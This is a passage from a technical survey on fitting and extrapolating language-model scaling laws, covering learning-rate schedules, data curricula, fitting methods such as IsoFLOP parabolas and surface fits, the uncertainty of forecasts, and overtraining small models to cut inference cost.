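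Another option is to average recent checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate. The average is less noisy than any single checkpoint, but in Hägele's experiments it closed only part of the gap to a proper cooldown. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) builds averaging into the optimizer, so a run can stop at any time. A 500-million-parameter model trained this way on 1,000 tokens per parameter matched the loss of the best conventional schedule with 31% less training. The final loss was no better at 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, so experiments of the usual length would have missed the benefit.

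### Putting the schedule into the formula

If the effect of a schedule is regular enough, a law can include it. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed

L = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, or the area under the schedule. It measures training progress better than the step count does, since a step at a tenth of the rate moves the model about a tenth as far. S₂ is the annealing area, which accounts for the benefit of lowering the rate. In the version used for vision-language models, each reduction in the rate adds to a running total that shrinks by 0.4% per step, and S₂ is the sum of that total over all steps. Each reduction's contribution to S₂ therefore grows gradually, reaching half of its final value after about 170 steps. Tissue and Wang fitted their law to one or two training curves and used it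 to predict the loss at any step of other schedules.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that the benefit of a lower rate arrives more slowly than the annealing area implies. They trained a model for 8,000 steps at a rate of 0.0003 and then cut the rate to 0.00009. They compared this run with one that kept the higher rate, at points where the learning rates summed to the same total, so 3,000 steps after the cut were matched with 900 more steps at the higher rate. The run with the cut had a lower loss, by a margin that grew to about 0.09 and then levelled off. A power law described this growth well, but the exponential implied by the annealing area levelled off too early.

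They then treated an arbitrary schedule as a long series of small cuts and added up the effects:

L(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − LD(t)

LD(t) = B × Σ (η_{k−1} − η_k) × [1 − (C × η_k^(−γ) × S_k(t) + 1)^(−β)], summed over steps k = 1 to t

The learning rate at step k is η_k. S₁(t) is the sum of the rates from the end of warmup to step t, S_W is the sum during warmup, and S_k(t) is the sum from step k to step t. The constants are different from those in Hoffmann's formula, although they use the same letters.

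The first two terms give the loss of a run kept at the peak learning rate until its rates add up to the same total. L₀ includes the loss that remains because of the model's size. LD(t) is the additional reduction from lowering the rate. Each cut contributes in proportion to its size, η_{k−1} − η_k. The bracket is zero at the moment of the cut and approaches one as training continues, so a cut made just before the end has very little time to take effect. The factor η_k^(−γ) lets the speed of this process depend on the new rate. At a constant rate there are no cuts, so LD(t) is zero.

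The team trained models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. For each size, they fitted the seven constants to three runs: one of 24,000 steps at a constant rate, one of 24,000 steps with a cosine schedule, and one of 16,000 steps in which the rate fell once to 30% of its peak. They then used the law to predict the loss for constant and cosine runs three times as long, two kinds of WSD run, and runs with a single cut to 10% or 60%. The mean absolute error in the loss was 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053 for the three sizes, compared with 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 for the law of Tissue and Wang on the same curves. Three cosine runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.001, so no law could have an error much below that level.

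So few runs are enough because the fit uses each run's whole loss curve. Luo and colleagues predicted a 128,000-step cosine run of the 400-million-parameter model from two 24,000-step curves. Fitting a conventional data-scaling law to the final losses of six cosine runs took about five times as much compute and gave more than three times the error.

Searching for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss is a harder test, because the search will exploit any mistake in the formula. With the multi-power law, the search produced a schedule that holds the learning rate constant for a long phase and then decays it to less than a twentieth of its peak. In real training runs, this schedule reached a final loss more than 0.02 below that of cosine, and also below that of WSD schedules with tuned decay lengths. The law had been fitted without any WSD runs. The researchers also prove that the same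 search with Tissue and Wang's annealing law leads to a degenerate schedule.

The multi-power law has no term for model size, so its constants must be refitted for each model. A team can use it to predict how a different schedule would affect a model they have already trained, but not how a larger model will perform. The law also assumes a fixed warmup, and its predictions were somewhat less accurate at higher peak learning rates.

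### Deriving the best schedule

Functional scaling laws reach a similar formula from theory. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, studied a much simpler learner, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features to noisy data. The features differ in strength according to a power law. For a model large enough that its size is no constraint, the loss above the irreducible level after step k is, up to constant factors,

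S(t_k) + Σ K(t_k − t_j) × η_j², summed over the earlier steps j

Here t_k is again the sum of learning rates up to step k. S is the part of the task still unlearned. It falls as t^(−s), where s is small for a hard task. Each step also adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and K describes how further training removes that noise. K falls as t^(−(2−1/q)), where q describes how quickly the features weaken. A higher learning rate speeds up both learning and the removal of old noise but adds more new noise. The formula can be rearranged into nearly the same form as the multi-power law, and it also fitted the loss curves of language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

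*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the best schedule from this formula. If the task is easy (s above 1 − 1/q), the rate should fall from the start. If it is hard, the rate should stay at the highest stable value for most of the run and fall only near the end, as in WSD. In both cases, the rate during the decay phase should be proportional to the fraction of that phase remaining, raised to the power 2q − 1. The schedule that Luo's team found by numerical search had a power of about 1.5, which is compatible with the theory if q is 1.25. However, the theory does not predict that value for language models.

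On hard tasks, learning-rate decay should take up a smaller share of the run as the run gets longer. Hägele's experiments are consistent with this: in a run of 200,000 steps, a decay over only the last 5% nearly matched a cosine schedule. A developer who copies the proportions of a short run may therefore start the decay too early in a long one.

The schedule can also change the scaling law's exponent. For an easy task with s = 1 and q = 2, the excess loss falls as D^(−1/2) with the best constant rate and as D^(−2/3) with the best decay. If language models behave the same way, subtracting a fixed amount from constant-rate losses will not give the losses of finished runs.

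### How accurate a conversion has to be

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a law to one of two types of learning-rate schedule and measured how well it predicted the loss curve under the other. Their law resembles that of Tissue and Wang, but it has a term for model size and accumulates the effect of the falling learning rate in a different way, which they consider more stable.

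| Model size | Cosine predicted from WSD | WSD predicted from cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.46% | 0.72% |
| 100 million | 0.23% | 0.41% |
| 500 million | 0.45% | 0.80% |

The figures are mean absolute errors over the curve, averaged over three random seeds. WSD was harder to predict at every size, perhaps because cosine runs lack the steep drop at the end of a WSD run. That drop is a small part of the curve, so the error in the final loss could be larger than the average.

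These errors are small relative to the loss, but they can be about as large as the differences between good training recipes. In the earlier example of a 2.9-billion-parameter model trained on 58 billion tokens, the predicted loss was 2.335. An error of 0.4% is about 0.009, and by Hoffmann's formula, lowering the loss by that much would take about 9% more training data. An error of 0.8% corresponds to about 19% more data. The advantage of linear decay over WSD in *Straight to Zero* was only 0.84%. A team that compares a new recipe trained with WSD to an old one trained with cosine could therefore mistake a conversion error for an improvement. If both recipes use the same schedule, most of the error should cancel.

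### When the data changes as the rate falls

All of these laws for language models assume that the data stays the same throughout training. Many developers save their best data for the end, when the learning rate is falling, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate. *MiniLingua* (2025), which presents a small model for European languages, raised the share of high-quality text during the final decay and attributed the sharp drop in loss to the new data. A falling learning rate produces a similar drop on its own, so the data may account for only part of it.

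The two changes can also work against each other. The learning rate determines how strongly each batch affects the weights, so when it decays to near zero, the last and best data have the least influence. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted so that the best text came last. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

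| Order of the data | WSD, decay to near zero | Constant rate, last six checkpoints averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 50.56 | 49.94 |
| Best text last | 50.34 | 50.95 |

Sorting the data raised the benchmark score by one point when the learning rate was constant, but slightly lowered it when the rate decayed. These differences in benchmark score are small, but the validation losses followed the same pattern, and the benefit of sorting shrank steadily as the team made the decay longer or deeper. The best final rate was close to zero with shuffled data and about a third of the peak with sorted data. A schedule tuned on uniform data, as in most scaling studies, is therefore wrong for a run where the best data comes last. The second training phase of *Puro-2B* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model, has since used sorted data and averaged checkpoints.

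The Index SLM team saw a related effect when it raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This improved the result with the WSD schedule but slightly worsened it with the cosine schedule, whose learning rate was already low by then. The team suspects that a model needs some time at a higher rate to adapt to new data.

The best place for high-quality data may be earlier than the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find it. The researchers trained a model on uniform data, then measured the finished model's loss on each training batch, in the original order. The batches with the lowest loss were the ones it had retained best. They then trained new models, placing the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time. The best position was where the loss curve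 was lowest, which could be well before the end under schedules that cut the learning rate in steps.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, extended the functional scaling law to data of changing quality, modeling quality as the amount of noise in the data. Their theory suggests keeping updates strong when the good data arrives and suppressing noise only at the end. They controlled both through the batch size, because a smaller batch gives more updates from the same text and a larger one averages out noise. In a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 108 billion tokens of mid-training data, average accuracy was 1.70 points higher than with WSD and 2.98 points higher than with cosine. Good data often also covers different subjects, such as mathematics, which the theory does not account for, so the result supports the recipe more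 than the theory.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which reports more than 250 runs, gives the most direct warning against using a different learning-rate schedule in small experiments than in the final run. The researchers continued training a 630-million-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed number were mathematical text, and measured the final loss on mathematics. Introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but saving it all for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant and everything else was the same. A team that compared these two plans at a constant rate would therefore choose the worse one for a run with a long decay.

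Loss was lowest when the learning rate stayed high after mathematics entered the training data and fell only later. When the data switched abruptly, the best decay covered the last 40% of the period in which the model saw mathematics, or only the last 20% in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters. That share stayed the same when the researchers changed the length of training or replaced the mathematics with code, but a developer would have to measure it again for each new architecture.

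## Fitting the curve and extrapolating it

Well-tuned, finished small runs give a developer only a table of model sizes, token counts and losses. To forecast from this table, the developer has to choose a formula and a way of fitting it, and careful teams have reached quite different answers from the same runs.

### Three ways to find the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best number of parameters N for a compute budget C.

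The envelope method uses whole training curves. The team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each with four cosine schedules, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest. They smoothed the loss curves and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. A power law fitted to the sizes of those models as a function of compute had an exponent of 0.50.

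The IsoFLOP method needs only final losses:

1. Choose several compute budgets. Hoffmann's team chose nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
2. At each budget, train models of different sizes, each on the number of tokens that uses up the budget, D = C/(6N).
3. Plot final loss against the logarithm of N. The loss is high at one end, where the models are too small, and at the other, where they see too little text. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size.
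4. Plot the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of the budget, fit a straight line and extend it. Its slope is the exponent, here 0.49.

The surface fit estimates all five constants of the loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, at once. A search program adjusts them to bring the logarithms of the predicted losses close to those of the observed ones. It measures the discrepancies with the Huber loss, which squares small ones but counts those above 0.001 only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs cannot dominate the fit. Such a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so the team started it from 4,500 different points and kept the best result.

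The allocation exponents then follow from α and β. Putting D = C/(6N) into the earlier condition for the best split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

so that

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If β is large, the loss due to limited data shrinks quickly as text is added, so more of any new compute should go into parameters. The constants A and B affect only the factor G. Hoffmann's surface fit gave an exponent of 0.46 for model size.

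The small differences between the exponents 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 lead to larger differences in the predictions the further the fits are extrapolated. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the IsoFLOP method gives a best training length of 26.5 trillion tokens, and the surface fit gives 94.1 trillion.

### A parabola on a lopsided curve

The IsoFLOP method is probably the most widely used of the three. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could recover the right allocation from losses calculated with a known formula, without any noise. It did when α and β were equal, but with Hoffmann's constants it gave the wrong number of tokens, even though every set of model sizes was centred on the true optimum.

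The error comes from fitting a symmetric parabola to a curve that may not be symmetric. At a fixed budget, one part of the loss falls as N^(−α) and another rises as N^β, so if α and β differ, one side of the curve is steeper than the other. The parabola's lowest point then lies too far towards the gentler side. It is off by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent comes out right and only the level is wrong.

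Czech and colleagues found that, with Hoffmann's constants, the method underestimated the best number of tokens by 0.3% when model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. When α was three times β, these errors rose to 1.7% and 23%.

A researcher also has to guess where the optimum lies before choosing which model sizes to train. If the guess is off by the same factor at every compute budget, again only the level of the fitted curve is wrong. If that factor changes steadily as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases the further the curve is extrapolated.

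The team used Llama 3 to check how much this matters in practice. They read the data points off Meta's published plot and repeated the parabola fits, which reproduced Meta's exponent of 0.537 for training tokens. They then fitted the surface to the same points. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the budget Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas gave about 60% more tokens than the surface did.

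Unequal exponents can't explain much of this gap, because α and β are nearly the same in the Llama 3 data. Almost all of the gap disappeared when the team removed points far to one side of the minimum, along with entire compute budgets where the loss curve was too flat for a parabola to locate a minimum reliably. The 60% figure still only compares two fits, since nobody trained the alternative model. But removing the doubtful points moved the parabola estimate close to the surface estimate, which is a good reason to trust the surface more.

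### Why a 60% error costs little

Czech's team calculated that, for Llama 3, a perfectly allocated run would need 6.5% less compute to reach the same loss. They put the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

Hoffmann's exponents give almost the same figure. At a fixed budget, training on 1.6 times too many tokens means using a model 1.6 times too small. This raises the loss due to limited model size by 17% and lowers the loss due to limited data by 12%. The two parts are of similar size near the optimum, so their sum rises by only about 1.1%. With the best allocation, this sum falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.154), so a run allocated that way would reach the same loss with about 6.7% less compute.

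If the number of tokens is wrong by a factor r that is not too far from one, the wasted share of the budget is roughly

½ × (α + β) × (ln r)²

Because the logarithm is squared, an error of 25% wastes only about 1.5% of the compute budget, while an error of a factor of three wastes about 31%. Waste that large is plausible. Czech and colleagues estimated that parabola fits to Hoffmann's data, extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, would waste 37.9% of the compute, or 12.5% after they had cleaned the data.

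### A simpler search

Their remedy is to fit the surface but search over only two of its five constants, α and β. Once these have trial values, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are known for every run, and ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B directly. This technique, called variable projection, repeats the regression for many pairs of α and β.

Searching over all five constants is difficult because the quality of the fit is extremely sensitive to some of them and hardly depends on others, so a program may stop before it has settled on values for the others. The condition number, a measure of this imbalance, fell from about 3.5 × 10^11 to 11 in the team's example.

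They tested each method on 9,216 noisy artificial experiments. The worst error in the exponent for model size was 716% with parabolas, 44% with the surface fit as Hoffmann's team had specified it, and 34% with variable projection. These experiments combined very unequal exponents with drifting model sizes to expose the weaknesses of parabolas. But even in ideal conditions, the estimates from parabolas had about eight times the variance of those from the other two methods.

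Variable projection works with squared errors in the loss itself, not with the Huber measure on logarithms. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, say that in their experience fits to the logarithm extrapolate better, so the easier search may lead to worse extrapolation. Variable projection also doesn't help if the formula is wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard formula with one that raises the sum of the model and data terms to a further fitted power. On one large collection of runs, the standard formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. The extra power nearly halved the error inside the range but reduced the error far outside it by only about 6%.

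### Repeating Hoffmann's surface fit

Hoffmann's surface fit disagreed with the other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fit was at fault. For two years, many researchers had taken the disagreement as a sign that the formula did not quite suit the data. Hoffmann's team had not published its losses, so Besiroglu's team recovered them from a figure, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its point and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the point's colour. They then refitted the formula to 240 runs.

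| Constants | E | α | β | Best model at Chinchilla's budget | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 93 |
| The same, before rounding | 1.6934 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 18 |

The last two columns come from putting each set of constants into the formula for N above, with C = 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The refit gives almost exactly the model that Hoffmann's team built, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For the earlier budget of 10^21 FLOP, the refit raises the best size from 1.8 to 2.8 billion parameters, with about 22 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

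Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team had averaged the discrepancies over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the search program stopped too early. One of the lead researchers on the original paper later confirmed this. The other mistake was printing β rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

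The early stop also made the error estimates too small. Hoffmann's team had refitted the formula to 100 random samples of their runs, and the 80% interval for the exponent of model size was 0.454 to 0.455. The search had barely moved from its starting point each time, so the answers hardly varied. Besiroglu's team calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval was about 50 times wider.

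Their refit also has weaknesses. The losses are approximate, about half of the original runs may be missing, and the team left out five badly fitting runs that used very little data. The constant B is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085. The practical advice is more reliable, because all three methods now support it. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is fairly robust to such discrepancies.

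### Choices that papers leave out

Besiroglu's team could find the mistake because Hoffmann's paper described its procedure in detail, which most papers don't do. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a scaling law, but only 28 described how they had fitted it, 19 provided their analysis code and 17 released their measurements or checkpoints. Most did not report any meaningful test of the law.

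Li's team tested whether these details matter by fitting laws to three collections of runs and changing one choice at a time. The collections were the reconstructed Hoffmann data, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and the team's own runs with models of up to 1 billion parameters.

The range of the data strongly affected the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters. When the law was fitted only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, it put the best ratio at large compute budgets below 18. When it was fitted only to runs with at least 22, it put that ratio above 22. A study that doesn't train models on both sides of the optimum may therefore just reproduce the researchers' initial guess.

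Starting the search from a published answer has a similar effect. On the reconstructed data, a search that began at Hoffmann's constants ended very close to them, even though the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a better fit. On the team's own runs, the full grid gave the law that differed most from Hoffmann's. Agreement with a published result is therefore weak evidence if the researchers started their search from it.

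A close fit does not guarantee an accurate extrapolation either. Li and colleagues compared runs using a properly tuned learning rate with runs using a fixed rate that suited only their largest models, and the badly tuned runs followed a scaling law more closely. Kaplan's law had the same problem.

The team recommends a checklist for reporting the formula, the training runs, the measurements and the fitting procedure. They don't prescribe a method, because they know of none that guarantees a good fit.

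### Lessons from 485 models

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families to find practical rules for fitting scaling laws. They fitted over 1,000 laws to different subsets of the smaller models in a family and measured how well each law predicted the loss of the largest model.

Choshen and colleagues' clearest advice is to fit losses from the whole course of training, except roughly the first 10%, rather than only the final loss. This seems to conflict with the warning that a checkpoint taken while the learning rate is still high has too high a loss. They accept that the practice is unprincipled, but it improved their predictions considerably, probably because their errors were large to begin with. They consider an error of about 4% the best normally achievable, while the unfinished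 schedule in the earlier cosine example added only about 2%. A team that hopes to predict a loss to within 0.5% can't ignore an error of that size.

They also found that larger models give better predictions, other things being equal. But a single model can be misleading, since retraining a model with a different random seed changed its loss by up to 3.5% in some reports. Several small models therefore sometimes give better predictions than one large one. A developer could also train the target model itself for about 30% of its planned length and extrapolate from there, which takes a lot of compute but avoids extrapolating in model size.

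The 4% figure seems too pessimistic for a purpose-built set of runs. On a loss of 2.3, it would be an error of about 0.09, far larger than the difference between most competing recipes. In experiments by Luo's team, the loss varied by only about 0.001 between seeds. Choshen's team collected model families from many laboratories, and few of the developers had designed them for fitting scaling laws. The advice suits someone who has to work with existing models, but a laboratory that trains its own can aim for much greater accuracy.

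### Two curves that part

Even with perfect measurements, a forecast can fail because the data do not determine the irreducible loss E. Suppose a team measures losses between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and writes x for C/10^18. Two possible laws are

Curve 1: L = 1.5 + 1.5 × x^(−0.10)

Curve 2: L = 1.9 + 1.1 × x^(−0.152)

| Compute (FLOP) | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.000 |
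| 10^19 | 2.691 | 2.675 | 0.016 |
| 10^20 | 2.446 | 2.446 | 0.000 |
| 10^21 | 2.252 | 2.285 | 0.033 |
| 10^23 | 1.974 | 2.091 | 0.117 |
| 10^25 | 1.799 | 1.995 | 0.196 |

The curves differ by at most 0.02 within the measured range. A slow fall towards a low limit looks much like a faster fall towards a higher one. With a little noise and only a few runs, a fitting program could return either curve.

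Far outside the range, the part of the loss that more compute can remove has mostly gone. At 10^25 FLOP this part is 0.30 on the first curve and 0.09 on the second, so E accounts for most of the predicted loss. The forecast therefore depends mainly on E, which nobody has measured, since even at 10^20 FLOP the loss is at least 0.5 above it. With still more compute, the difference between the forecasts would approach 0.4, the difference between the two values of E.

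The disagreement looks even larger in terms of compute. The second curve reaches a loss of 1.995 at 10^25 FLOP, while the first reaches it at about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 150 times less.

Hoffmann's surface shows the same effect. The original unrounded constants and those of Besiroglu's team predict losses only 0.01 apart for the best model at 10^21 FLOP. The difference is 0.06 at Chinchilla's budget and 0.08 at Llama 3's. Lourie's team encountered the same uncertainty about E. The best allocation doesn't depend directly on E, but an error in E is usually offset by errors in the fitted exponents, which do affect the allocation.

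Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this ambiguity in four real sets of runs. They fitted the surface in the standard way, then searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well but gave the highest or lowest possible predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the extremes, depending on the dataset.

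Part of this range comes from poor optimization, because the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei established that minimum with an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error any fit in a box could have, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best fit. A better search narrows the range but may not remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

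These ranges show the most extreme predictions, not the most likely ones. One of the four datasets comes from Marin's Delphi project, whose forecast was very accurate over the same distance. A team can therefore choose a good curve from a wide range of possible ones, but no one can tell from the quality of the fit alone that it has done so.

### What to report with a forecast

The best test of a scaling law is a larger run that was not used to fit it. Delphi is a good example. Marin's model page *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* lists test runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, with several random seeds. Because the team had published its forecast beforehand, it could not adjust the formula after seeing the results. Testing at several budgets also shows whether the error grows steadily with scale, which a single budget cannot show.

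A forecast also needs an interval and an explanation of what that interval covers. Resampling the runs and refitting, as Besiroglu's team did 4,000 times, measures how much the fit depends on which runs were used. It doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. A team can get some idea of that uncertainty by fitting two or three plausible formulas and reporting all their predictions, along with predictions from other constants that fit almost as well.

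A forecast should be reported with both its interval and the distance of the extrapolation, preferably as a ratio of compute. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, using constants for model size from another model family. The error was 15% when the largest model in the fit had 30 billion parameters, 25% with 13 billion and 37% with 8.7 billion. Accuracy over a factor of ten in compute is therefore weak evidence of accuracy over a factor of 1,000.

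Fitting a curve without the largest existing runs and then predicting them is a first test that needs no new training, but both curves in the example above would pass it because they agree throughout the measured range. One more run at 10^21 FLOP would distinguish them, since they differ there by 0.033, about 30 times the variation between seeds that Luo's team observed. That run would use 0.01% as much compute as the 10^25 FLOP run it helps to predict.

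## Choosing model size when the model will be heavily used

A developer can use a well-fitted scaling law to find the model size that gives the lowest loss for a training budget, but this calculation leaves out the computation needed to run the model after training. That computation matters when the model will serve many requests, because each token it reads or writes takes computation in proportion to its number of parameters. Many developers therefore overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. Reaching a given loss this way takes more training computation, but with enough use the smaller model makes up for it by needing less computation per token.

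Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, about 286 per parameter, which is 14 times the usual recommendation of 20. It trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists such figures as multiples of the recommended ratio, but they are tokens per parameter.

### Adding the cost of use

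Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, write the compute a model needs over its lifetime as

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process in use, including both prompts and answers. Each token takes only 2N operations because the model is no longer learning. Hoffmann's team looked for the lowest loss at a fixed compute, whereas Sardana's team looked for the lowest total compute that reaches a fixed loss. Sardana's team assumed that demand depends only on the model's quality and that the developer can estimate demand before training.

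With the standard loss formula, the minimum lies where

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/(3D))

If nobody uses the model, D_inf is zero and this reduces to the earlier condition for the compute-optimal split. Expected use makes the last factor larger, which favours a smaller N and a larger D. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the compute-optimal ratio multiplied by (1 + D_inf/(3D))^(1/α). The table assumes α = 0.35, close to both exponents in the refit by Besiroglu's team, and a compute-optimal ratio of 20.

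| Tokens served for each training token | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 3 | 145 |
| 10 | 1,300 |

Sardana and colleagues give the example of a developer who plans a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same predicted loss if it is trained for longer. The smaller model takes about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more to train but 2.4 × 10^22 less to run, so total compute falls by 17%. To match a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens with the least total compute, the developer would train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which takes 28% less compute overall.

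These calculations use Hoffmann's original constants, which put the compute-optimal ratio for the 13-billion-parameter model at about 47 tokens per parameter. With the constants from Besiroglu's refit, that ratio is 20, and the case for smaller models is stronger because switching to a 7-billion-parameter model with about 80 tokens per parameter saves roughly 28% instead of 17%.

Counting operations also understates the cost of use. During training, a chip typically achieves 40% to 60% of its maximum speed. When a model generates text, it produces one token at a time, and the chip may achieve only 1%. Sardana and colleagues repeated their calculation with hardware prices and these speeds, for requests averaging 70 tokens of prompt and 215 of answer. For 7 billion such requests, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters needs only 1.3% more operations than the equally good model that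 needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest equally good model.

Llama 3 8B shows how much use a small model may need to make up for its extra training compute. Under the assumptions of the table, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss with about a fifth of the training compute, but would need over four times as much compute for every token served. Llama 3 8B would use less compute in total after serving about 11 trillion tokens, and would probably cost less much sooner. This estimate applies the formula at 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the ratios in Hoffmann's experiments.

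### Whether the law holds in very long runs

The argument for overtraining depends on small models continuing to improve as they train on more text. Sardana's team trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The loss kept falling throughout. But the team trained only the 150-million-parameter model on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others on at most 1,000.

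The loss fell more slowly than a conventional scaling law would predict. When the team fitted the standard formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it got a data exponent β of 0.13 and an irreducible loss E of 0.17. With all runs included, these rose to 0.24 and 1.45. The first fit predicts that raising the ratio for a 150-million-parameter model from 100 to 10,000 would lower the loss by about 0.56, while the second predicts about 0.34. The first fit's E is so low that it greatly overestimates how far the loss can fall. Even the second fit described the longest runs of the smallest model poorly, so the formula itself may be too rigid to cover this range.

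Gadre and colleagues, whose accurate loss forecasts came up earlier, had more success with extreme ratios. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. To study overtraining directly, they rewrote the loss formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N. If α and β are equal, it becomes

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η), with η = α/2

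For a fixed ratio M of tokens to parameters, the reducible loss (the part above E) falls as a power of compute, with the same exponent for every ratio. On a logarithmic plot, models with different ratios should therefore lie on parallel lines, and they did for ratios from 20 to 640. Sardana's team also found nearly parallel lines for ratios from 20 to 500. Overtraining by a given factor thus raises the reducible loss by the same percentage at any scale. With α = 0.35 and a best ratio of 20, training on 640 tokens per parameter raises it by about 19% compared with training at the best ratio with the same compute.

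Gadre's team fitted the law to only five runs. Four models, with 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters, were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and a second 11-million-parameter model was trained on 320. Training all five took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 100 hours on one GPU. The fit predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 0.7%. The error was also 0.7% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

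The overtrained run in the fit probably explains much of the difference from Sardana's result, because it showed how quickly the benefit of extra text declines. That run used only about 1% of the compute for the five runs, so a developer who plans to overtrain should include several like it.

The law did not fit models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter, and its predictions were often poor when Gadre's team trained models on filtered English web text and measured their loss on code. Every run used new text throughout, but a production run of this length may have to repeat some data.

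### Predicting task errors for overtrained models

Equal loss is useful as a target only if it means roughly equal performance. Gadre and colleagues therefore fitted a second curve, from loss to the average share of wrong answers on a set of tasks:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ are fitted to the data. Since perplexity is e^L, the error is also a power law in perplexity. The error approaches ε at high loss and falls as the loss declines. To make a forecast, the team predicts the loss from C and M, then converts it into an error rate.

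The average covered 17 tasks, each chosen because at least one 154-million-parameter model had scored 10 percentage points above chance on it. This fit also included a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which raised the total compute to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about a twentieth of that used for the 6.9-billion-parameter target. For models trained on the RedPajama collection, the relative error in the predicted average was 0.05% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 3.6% for the overtrained one. On the other two collections, the error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was 0.14% and 2.94%.

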